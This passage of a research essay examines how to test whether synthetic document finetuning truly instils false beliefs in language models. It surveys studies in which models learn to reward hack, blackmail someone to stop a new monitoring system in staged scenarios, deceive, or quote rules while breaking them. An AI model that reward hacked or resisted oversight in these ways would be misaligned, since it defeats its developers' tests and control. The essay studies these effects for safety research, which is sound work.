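| Arithmetic varies by place, 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
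| Arithmetic varies by place, 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

Training raised the probability of the injected claim every time. But in the larger model, the probability of the claim's consequences rose only for the arithmetic claim, perhaps because it affects so many other claims. The larger model's reading for the baking advice rose a lot but stayed below 0.5, so the probe didn't clearly classify even the injected claim as true.

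These numbers are better treated as rough scores than as probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but in the smaller model the averages for the dwarf planet added up to 1.20 before training and 1.25 afterwards. In the larger model, the consequences of the dwarf planet and their negations both became less likely, which is impossible for consistent probabilities.

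### Whether strong prior beliefs resist

The post also reports that related claims were easier to shift when the model started out very sure about them. Low starting probabilities rose the most, and high ones fell the most. The rank correlation between a claim's starting probability and its change averaged −0.67 for consequences and −0.39 for negations.

Part of this pattern is to be expected whatever the training does. Let *x* be the reading before training and *y* the reading afterwards. If the two vary by the same amount and have a correlation of *r*, then

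correlation between *x* and (*y* − *x*) = −√((1 − *r*)/2).

With *r* = 0.5, this gives −0.5 even if the average reading doesn't change. Unrelated control claims showed no such trend, so noise in the probe probably isn't the whole explanation. But a claim that starts at 0.95 also has far more room to fall than to rise.

The fall among likely consequences is also odd because learning the injected fact should have made them even more likely. A shift towards the middle from both ends looks more like a general loss of certainty than like reasoning from the new fact.

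This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that plausible facts are easier to inject. The post measured how much the readings changed, while Slocum and colleagues measured how strongly the model agreed with the fact in the end. The reading for an implausible claim can rise more and still end lower. In the table, the larger model's reading for the baking advice rises by 0.38 and ends at 0.47, while its reading for the dwarf planet rises by only 0.09 and ends at 0.94.

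The post reports some evidence of a general loss of certainty. The test used 40 simple true and false statements unrelated to the injected facts, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, and measured the gap between the average probe readings for the true and false ones.

| Training data for the 8B model | Gap between true and false statements |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 0.78 |
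| New dwarf planet | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking conversations | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.75 |

The gap still shrank when the author trained a new probe after the fine-tuning, so an outdated probe doesn't explain the result. The author concluded that false facts in particular make it harder to separate truth from falsehood. But the mathematics problems shrank the gap almost as much as the false facts did on average, so a change of subject or style might be enough to shrink it. SDF on a *true* fact would again be a better control, but the study didn't include that.

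In the Eiffel Tower example, this means probing a set of simple, unrelated facts before and after the training. If the readings for those facts also drift towards the middle, a lower reading for "the Eiffel Tower is standing" may come more from that drift than from the injected claim that it was demolished.

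## Whether the injected belief changes what the model learns next

The challenges and probes test a model as the injection left it. An experimenter can also train the model further on something else and see what it learns. Someone who thinks a coin is fair will attribute ten heads in a row to luck, while someone who already suspects a trick coin will take them as confirmation. Similarly, a belief that a model really uses should affect what it learns from new examples. A questionnaire given before the further training can't measure this effect.

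Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that earlier training can make a model use one new statement more than another, even when it memorizes both equally well. They gave a small model definitions that linked made-up names to famous people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the questions and answers in the same training data and the other only for definitions that didn't. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions and answers. It learned to predict both kinds equally well, but when it answered questions about the new names, it relied slightly more on the definitions with the trustworthy string.

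### Approving of cheating, then learning to cheat

Jose and Stastny applied this idea to a belief injected with SDF. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way also starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. Learning to reward hack can cause this. A known remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but the misbehaviour spreads less.

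The idealized reasoning used for the old bird names suggests why the remedy might work. Here the two explanations are that a bad character is hacking or that a good one is:

P(bad | hacks) / P(good | hacks) = [P(hacks | bad) / P(hacks | good)] × [P(bad) / P(good)].

If bad characters hack 90% of the time and good ones 3%, learning to hack multiplies the odds of a bad character by 30. If good characters also hack 90% of the time, the odds don't change. The prompt gives a good character a reason to hack. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could provide that reason in advance, so that nobody would have to control the later training.

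They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens), ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per fact. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. Afterwards, the model expressed this view in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates. It also rated examples of reward hacking more favourably than the original model did.

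The models then went through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The prompt hinted at ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, and by the end the models that had learned to hack did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then calculated a misalignment score from ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for behaviour such as deception. The other two came from staged office scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or could frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

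The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents had apparently made the problem worse. Because the two groups did not overlap, the p-value was the lowest this test could give, 1/126 or about 0.008, as there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. However, the sample is only nine runs of one model.

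Part of the gap also existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny aren't sure why. Leaving that scenario out shows more clearly what the later training did.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

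The score rose by 0.033 without the documents and by 0.134 with them, about four times as much. When the researchers closed the loopholes in the tasks, the model with the documents reached only 0.334, so most of its rise came from learning to hack.

Inoculation prompting worked much better. Models trained without the documents but with the message in their prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. But the improvement may be incomplete, because *Conditional misalignment* reports that models trained this way can misbehave again when a prompt resembles their training data. Jose and Stastny mention that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in its own models.

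### Is overriding an old association the hard part?

Jose and Stastny then tried to create a new association, using about 19,000 documents that described reward-hacking models as *consequentialist*, meaning that they judge actions by their results. Learning to hack didn't normally make Llama reason this way, and the documents alone had little effect. After both kinds of training, Llama gave consequentialist reasons much more often. From this contrast, Jose and Stastny concluded that it is harder for SDF to override an existing association, such as the link between reward hacking and bad character, than to create a new one.

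The table shows that, without the documents, learning to hack barely raised the score on the nine remaining measures, so there was little for the documents to prevent. The documents seem to have strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour, as Jose and Stastny suspect, rather than left an old link intact.

The content of the documents may partly explain this result. The published sample, an imaginary magazine essay from 2035, praises AI systems for finding loopholes and reporting them, and contrasts this with exploiting them silently. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing the tests, whether or not it reported anything, so a model that had fully accepted the essay could still have regarded its own behaviour as bad. The inoculation prompt avoided this problem because it was about the training run itself. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific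 exploits might have worked better.

SDF can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the injected belief. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, studied the effects of training on documents after a model has become an assistant, as Jose and Stastny did. In Llama 3.3 70B, a measure of how decisively the model preferred one thing to another fell from 84.8 to 41.6. The model also confused invented things with real ones, as Sutradhar and Roger's SDF models had. Adding a masked marker to the documents, as Jose and Stastny did, largely prevented this confusion in a smaller model. Researchers could test how much the damage matters by repeating the reinforcement learning on a model that had undergone SDF on a neutral subject.

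Two other studies suggest that new associations aren't reliably easy to teach either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token with no previous meaning for the model. Their documents described AI systems that misbehave only when this token is present. They then trained models to give dangerous advice with the token in the prompt, and tested them without it. In a model with 120 billion parameters, the documents cut the rate of dangerous advice from 49% to 21%. The same method had no consistent effect at 30 billion parameters and mixed effects at 550 billion.

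Even at 120 billion, the model hadn't learned exactly what the documents described. Adding the ordinary word "quarantine", which resembled the invented token's name, to the prompt raised the rate from 21% to 51%. More documents didn't reliably help, since misbehaviour was lowest at 300 million tokens and higher at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models may learn the examples of misbehaviour more readily than the condition attached to them.

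In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) also invented a world to avoid the model's existing associations. In it, an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. When the two policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had determined which policy the model learned from the ambiguous examples, which is the effect a deep belief should have.

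But after the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. So a few contrary examples may override even a new association that shapes later learning, and the model's stated views may not reveal the change.

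### Mixed results from other training pipelines

In one experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on documents that linked a taste for certain cheeses with either pro-American values or a concern for affordability. They then trained it only on the cheese preference, and the model moved towards whichever value the documents had linked to that preference.

Baines and colleagues repeated this experiment on six models. They noted that documents about American values might make a model more pro-American without any training on cheese, so they measured the *interaction*,

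[*T*(documents, training) − *T*(no documents, training)] − [*T*(documents, no training) − *T*(no documents, no training)],

where *T* is how strongly the model expresses the value. The first bracket measures the effect of the documents when cheese training follows, and the second measures their effect without it. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effect is therefore real in some models, but nobody could count on it in a new one.

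In another of Li and colleagues' experiments that Baines and colleagues reproduced, the documents did offer some protection against bad examples. When 2% of the later training examples contradicted the intended values, one model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 31% with the documents and 65% without them.

Results with a more realistic training process were weaker. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that described AI systems choosing well or, in a separate run, choosing badly. They then trained both models to reason about mathematics and programming. The two models still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On more realistic conversations, both scored at least as high as a model trained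 without the documents, and on agentic tasks, all three had about the same average score.

One possible explanation is that both sets of documents drew the model's attention to alignment, and that this mattered more than what the AI systems in them chose. The documents were also fictional scenarios about behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a factual belief would survive the same training.

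Jose and Stastny also describe *(Mis)generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, in which Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) tried to limit the side effects of training a model to comply with every request. Training on conversations based on a written set of principles worked no better when they added SDF, and the models with SDF misbehaved more under particular conditions.

All these studies concern values or the behaviour of AI systems. A model that has learned that developers find reward hacking useful can still associate it with villains, and it is hard to say exactly what the model should then learn from hacking. A historical fact can have more definite consequences for later learning, so it suits this test better.

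### What a travel agency could teach the model

The experimenter needs training examples that teach one lesson if the Eiffel Tower is standing and another if Paris dismantled it in 1909. Suppose an invented travel agency sends its clients to one high viewpoint in each city. In Chicago and Dubai it chooses the tallest skyscraper, which is also the city's tallest structure. In Paris it chooses the Montparnasse Tower, an office block that is the city's second-tallest structure, after the Eiffel Tower.

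If the Eiffel Tower is standing, the agency chose an office building over a taller structure, and the model should infer that the agency prefers skyscrapers. If the Eiffel Tower is gone, the Montparnasse Tower is the tallest structure in Paris, and the examples fit a simpler rule of always choosing the tallest.

The test question is where the agency sends its clients in Toronto. The CN Tower, a communications tower, is much taller than any of the city's skyscrapers, so the two rules give different answers. The question mentions neither Paris nor the Eiffel Tower, and the demolition documents should leave out the Montparnasse Tower and the agency. A model could then give the expected answer only if the injected fact had affected what it learned from the examples.

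These invented figures show the share of answers that name the CN Tower.

| Model | Before the agency examples | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true documents about Paris | 60% | 25% |
| Trained on the demolition | 65% | 80% |

The interaction is (80 − 25) − (65 − 60), or 50 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference matters because documents about a famous tower might make a model mention towers more often everywhere.

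The experimenter should first check that the unmodified model learns to prefer skyscrapers. If it names the CN Tower instead, even a fact learned in pretraining doesn't affect what the model learns from these examples, and it would be unfair to expect the injected fact to have a greater effect. The agency examples should also include several cities with ordinary skyscrapers but follow only one pattern of choices, since Baines and colleagues' result suggests that a few stray examples could determine the outcome.

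The injected fact about the Eiffel Tower may fade during the second round of training, so it is also useful to test the model on it again afterward. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that models generally lost directly edited facts more easily in later fine-tuning than facts from pretraining. Their main experiments used a small model from 2019 and didn't include SDF, so the size of the loss may differ here.

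Repeating the experiment with an invented city would test Jose and Stastny's conclusion more directly, because the models would have no earlier knowledge of the city to override. One model would learn that the city's great tower was demolished in 1909, and another that it is still standing. Both would then see the agency send its clients to an office block in that city. If the demolition changed what the model learned from this in the invented city but not in Paris, prior knowledge of the Eiffel Tower would be the most likely reason for the difference.

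## How a pass or a failure can mislead

A model trained on documents saying the Eiffel Tower was demolished might leave it out of most of its Paris itineraries because it believes the claim, is playing a part, or is reciting those documents. A model that includes the tower may have learned the false fact but failed the test because the task was badly chosen. These explanations predict different results in other tests, so an experimenter can often tell them apart.

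### Playing someone who believes it

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*) looked for clear examples of AI deception on which to test a lie detector, and found that many published examples could just as well be acting. In one example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that they were, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would.

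A diary from a Paris without the tower could be the same kind of performance. Smith and colleagues point out that SDF doesn't remove this doubt. They expect a belief's stability across contexts to depend mostly on its content, whether or not it came from fine-tuning.

They asked prompted models whether they would expect to see a given prompt in real use, and the Gemini models rated most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. They also followed MASK scenes with "You can stop roleplaying now" and a question about the model's identity. Gemini then almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

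An experimenter could end each tower scenario the same way and then ask the earlier question about what a visitor would find at the site. For comparison, the unmodified model should go through the same steps after being told to pretend that the tower is gone. Because the instruction implies that the earlier text was pretence, it should also be tested on a true fact, to check that a model that has just described the Louvre doesn't then deny that the museum exists.

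This check may not distinguish a belief from a role that the model has trouble leaving. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini out of the role. This didn't happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen or gave it a more far-fetched character. They concluded that a plausible prompt may change what a model actually believes about itself. A model that still describes the tower as gone after the release might likewise be in a role that it no longer separates from its own view. Such a role would hardly differ from a belief for the purpose of predicting the model's scenarios.

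Actions could provide better evidence. Smith and colleagues note that a chatbot's statements and conduct are both text, so there is little conduct to compare with what it says. If a model has a search tool and a travel budget, its actions could reveal more about what it believes. The experimenter could record its first search before any results come back. A search for Eiffel Tower tickets would be hard to reconcile with a belief that the tower is gone.

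### Repetition and recall

SDF can make a model bring up the injected fact everywhere, and a lenient judge may count each mention as a success. An itinerary might open with a sentence about the tower's demolition and otherwise match what the unmodified model would have written. The experimenter can check for this by recalculating the results using only scenarios that never mention the demolition. If the tower is missing from those far more often than from the unmodified model's scenarios, repetition of the injected fact can't explain the difference.

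This matters most for models deliberately trained to mention the fact, as in Højmark and Scheurer's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026). A high follow rate from such a model needs to be compared with its responses to the Lyon diary prompt and other irrelevant prompts.

A model can also pass because a training document contained the tested consequence. Filtering helps, but the documents vary too much for anyone to foresee everything they will contain. Sutradhar and Roger combine 18 document types with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing, which allows 1,296 combinations for a single fact.

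After a pass, the experimenter can also remove the few hundred training documents most similar to the successful scenario and train again. If the new model still leaves the tower out of its wartime captions, it probably inferred the tower's absence. If the tower appears, training another model with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed instead would show whether losing the similar documents in particular caused the change.

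### When invented things start to seem real

A model might also agree that the tower is gone because training has made it more willing to accept false claims in general. The earlier real-or-fictional test gives some reason to worry about this. Sutradhar and Roger paired each invented thing with a real one of the same type, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to "real". The SDF column averages 25 models, each trained on one false fact.

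| | Original model | Ordinary SDF | Prompt-conditioned SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real things | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.958 |
| Invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.116 |
| Separation | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.842 |

Nearly all the loss of separation between real and invented things came from the models accepting invented things as real, since their confidence in real things did not change. The separation fell much less for well-known fictional places such as Hogwarts, from 0.992 to 0.925.

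Nutter and colleagues, who devised the test, call this loss of separation *reality drift*. They found more of it in Qwen3-14B after training on documents about AI systems with hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. The separation between real and made-up things fell from 0.874 to 0.314, and famous fiction was now affected too. The probability assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

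Their probes of the model's activations showed a different pattern. The figure for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the figure for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. So it isn't clear whether SDF makes a model credulous or just less sure of the boundary between real and made-up things. Either could distort a scenario test. The experimenter can check by asking about false claims that nobody injected, such as that London took down Nelson's Column in 1912. If the model now accepts that too, its agreement about the Eiffel Tower is much weaker evidence that it learned the injected fact.

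Nutter and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from training on documents *after* a model has become an assistant. They propose *grafting*, which learns the change on the earlier, pretrained version and adds it to the assistant:

*θ*_grafted = *θ*_assistant + Δ_pretrained.

*θ* stands for a model's weights and Δ for the change that the documents produce. The experiment used five false facts in Qwen3-14B. Grafting injected the facts a little less strongly than ordinary SDF, so the experiment also compared it with an earlier stage of ordinary SDF at which belief was about the same.

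| | Unmodified | Ordinary SDF | Ordinary SDF, earlier stage | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false facts | 9.8% | 92.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Average on ability tests | 78.9 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Separation of real and made-up | 0.873 | 0.674 | 0.603 | 0.805 |
| Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

Grafting looks clearly better here, though these results don't show whether a grafted fact reaches distant consequences. In Llama 3.3 70B, grafted models scored 42.5 for the trained habits, compared with 74.6 for ordinary SDF models. An experimenter who switched to grafting might therefore get fewer false passes and more failures. The masked marker involves a similar tradeoff, since it limits reality drift but lowered the ordinary SDF models' scores for the trained habits by 12.8 points.

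The damage to general ability varies a lot with the training. Sutradhar and Roger found none, but when Nutter and colleagues ran SDF on an assistant they had trained themselves, it scored 3% on school mathematics problems, compared with 82% without SDF. A model that damaged can't make a useful estimate of a city's income, whatever it believes about the tower.

### Two more models to train

Comparing the SDF model only with the unmodified one doesn't show whether a difference comes from the false fact or from the training itself. Two additional models would separate these effects. One learns a true fact from documents made in the same way, in this case that radio saved the Eiffel Tower in 1909. The other learns an unrelated false fact, such as that honey spoils quickly.

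| Model | Paris itineraries without the tower | Lyon diaries that mention it | P(real) for invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10% | 1% | 0.01 |
| True story of 1909 | 4% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Honey spoils quickly | 12% | 1% | 0.31 |
| Tower demolished | 70% | 16% | 0.33 |

The honey model was trained on documents unrelated to Paris, so it measures how much SDF changes Paris itineraries regardless of what the documents say. It dropped the tower from 12% of its itineraries, compared with 70% for the model trained on the demolition, so the demolition accounts for the difference of 58 percentage points. If the honey model had dropped the tower from 50%, most of the apparent success would have been general damage from SDF.

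A model trained on the true story mentions the tower in diaries from Lyon almost as often as the demolition model does, so the subject of the documents, not the false claim, probably causes these odd mentions. The last column would show that any SDF on this scale makes a model worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones.

The true-fact model is a poor baseline for the itineraries themselves, because training on thousands of documents about a surviving tower makes the model more likely to recommend it, so the experiment also needs the honey model. A third option is to replace each synthetic document with ordinary text of the same length, as Nutter and colleagues did in one experiment. This would isolate the effect of extra training.

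### When the task is at fault

Some prompts ask for a kind of text in which the tower usually appears. A model asked for a Paris love story may draw on hundreds of stories that include the tower, and a model asked for the front page of *Le Figaro* on a particular day in 1925 may reproduce something close to a real page. These reversions to real history should cluster by genre. The experimenter can test the same consequence with a mundane document, such as a coach company's list of stops. If the tower appears in the love stories but never in the list of stops, the genre is the more likely cause. Using an invented newspaper would make copying from an archive less likely.

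A model can also keep generating after its text is finished. Højmark and Scheurer found that SDF models sometimes trailed off into random tokens or something resembling a web page. This happened in 2% to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b and almost never in those from Kimi K2.5. A judge could count a diary as a reversion because of tourist advice that the model added after the diary ended. The judge should read only up to the natural ending, and the experimenter should report these cases separately.

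Models can also fail on consequences that the false fact doesn't settle. Sutradhar and Roger told a small model, OLMo-2-7B, that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and asked how this fitted with Apple's own account of starting in California in 1976. The model explained the Californian headquarters as a later rebranding, but it also said that a designer drew the Apple logo in 1977 for "the original Apple Computer". The judge passed this answer, though a strict reader might call the logo a reversion to the real history. The false fact leaves open what happened to the Apple of the 1970s, so neither verdict is obviously right.

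When the universe context doesn't settle a consequence, the generated scenarios tend to conflict with one another as well as with the judge's assessment. Before the test, several people could read the context and independently predict each consequence. The experimenter would then drop any consequence on which they disagreed.

The model may also be unable to do the reasoning the task requires, whatever the premise. In another sample, Sutradhar and Roger gave Llama 3.1 8B the false fact that the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992 and asked how many shuttle missions flew between the *Challenger* disaster and that launch. The model answered none. Shuttles had been flying again since 1988, so the answer is wrong for both 1992 and the real launch date, 1990. The judge counted it as following the false fact, so poor reasoning can occur in passes as well as failures.

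The prompted comparison from earlier gives a way to allow for this. Let *F*₀ be the unmodified model's follow rate, *F*_prompt its rate with the fact in the prompt, and *F*_SDF the fine-tuned model's rate without it. The share of the achievable improvement that SDF delivers is

(*F*_SDF − *F*₀) / (*F*_prompt − *F*₀).

With the earlier invented rates of 5%, 80% and 50%, this gives 45/75, or 60%. The result depends on how good the prompt is. Slocum and colleagues found that pasting the universe context into the prompt worked worse than the best of their 20 persuasive prompts. If a weaker prompt had reached only 60%, the same fine-tuned model would have scored 45/55, or 82%.

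Stating a fact in the prompt also draws attention to it, so a second comparison should use a real disappearance that the model learned about in pretraining. New York's twin towers, for example, appear in a lot of text written before they were destroyed in 2001. If the unmodified model sometimes includes them in a 2010 skyline, a few lapses about the Eiffel Tower don't show that the injected fact is shallower than a real one.

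### Can a model tell that the documents are fabricated?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a 2026 post, discusses synthetic documents that show AI systems behaving well, which some developers add to pretraining. It argues that capable models will recognise these documents as synthetic, because nothing else in the training data refers to the events in them and models are good at inferring where a text came from. The post cites the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which a model relied slightly more on definitions that carried a mark of reliability. If models similarly treat fabricated documents as unreliable, they may learn what the documents contain without accepting it as true.

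The post speculates that a model might turn against its makers, like a child who discovers that its parents raised it on a false picture of the world. For a scenario test, the earlier step, in which the model detects that a fact was planted, matters more. A model that had detected that the demolition was planted could describe it perfectly when asked and still write an itinerary as if it had never happened. It might also infer what the researchers wanted and provide it.

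One commenter replied that there was no empirical evidence for the claim, and that Slocum and colleagues had found that the apparent credibility of sources made little difference. The post's author answered that the most implausible facts in that study did look different inside the model, and that larger models, with firmer knowledge of the world, might treat more facts that way. The author added that one alignment pretraining project used 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, while the study used 20 million per fact.

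The evidence on credibility is weaker than the commenter suggests. Slocum and colleagues changed the people and institutions named in the documents, but a language model wrote every version. If the trained model gave less weight to all machine-written text, comparing the versions couldn't have revealed it. Training on the documents usually instilled the false fact, which is a better argument that the model didn't give them much less weight.

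Another commenter doubted that a model would notice anything during pretraining, when it has little awareness of its own situation. It would have to remember the documents in detail later and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text in its training. This seems a strong reply for now, because as long as developers also use machine-written text to teach true things, a machine-written style is a poor guide to whether a claim is false. But a claim that contradicts everything else the model has read about Paris can still stand out, whatever its style.

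Slocum and colleagues report that SDF was more effective on larger models and still worked when models had information about the technique. They consider this evidence limited and say it is unclear how SDF would affect much more capable models. Information about SDF also doesn't identify which facts researchers planted, so even a model trained on every paper about it could have no basis for singling out an ordinary-looking claim about Dustin Johnson.

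In a discussion of SDF, one researcher proposed a more demanding test, in which a model is taught 100 false facts, trained on 50 of them to tell false from true, and then tested on whether it can identify the other 50. Success would mean the model had kept some usable difference between what it learned from the documents and what it learned elsewhere. The researcher expected existing SDF models to retain such a difference. As with the adversarial probe, the test should include injected true facts.

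A simpler experiment would use a real event from after the model's cutoff. Researchers would train one copy of the model on news articles written by people about the event, and another on the same number of synthetic documents with the same content. If the second copy used the event less in its scenarios, that would show that synthetic text has a weaker effect on the model even when the fact is true.

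### The objection to planting falsehoods

Even if the method works, some people think developers shouldn't use it. The critic who compared SDF with *Pravda* argued that deceiving models sets them and their developers against each other and could make the models more paranoid. Pretraining data inevitably contains spam and propaganda, but fine-tuning is the nearest thing a model has to instruction from a trusted source. Using it to plant falsehoods gives the model a reason to distrust that source.

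One of Wang's co-authors thought this concern applied much less to research copies, but agreed that it was serious for widely deployed models and recommended caution and disclosure for those. A virology professor, for example, might tell students that the course will include some false information to hinder anyone who wants to build a weapon. Most students would accept this and still trust the professor about other things.

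The critic still worried that telling a model its most trusted source sometimes lies might lead it to doubt everything from that source. It is also hard to keep research and deployment separate, because safety experiments are most useful when the research model can't tell that it isn't deployed, so a deployed model can't be sure which kind it is either. The co-author admitted being uncertain about this, and added that laboratories already tell research models many falsehoods in tests. The co-author still hoped to preserve a way for developers to make promises that a deployed model could believe.

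In the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, the post's author and both commenters favoured telling models what synthetic documents are for, and one commenter doubted that this would make the documents less effective. Disclosure is harder for a false history of Paris than for stories about well-behaved AI systems, because a document labelled as false gives the model no reason to believe it. A general disclosure is still possible, and the warning described earlier, about false fine-tuning, did little to weaken SDF beliefs. An experimenter could give the tower model the same warning, keep the model out of public use, and measure how much the warning changes its scenarios.
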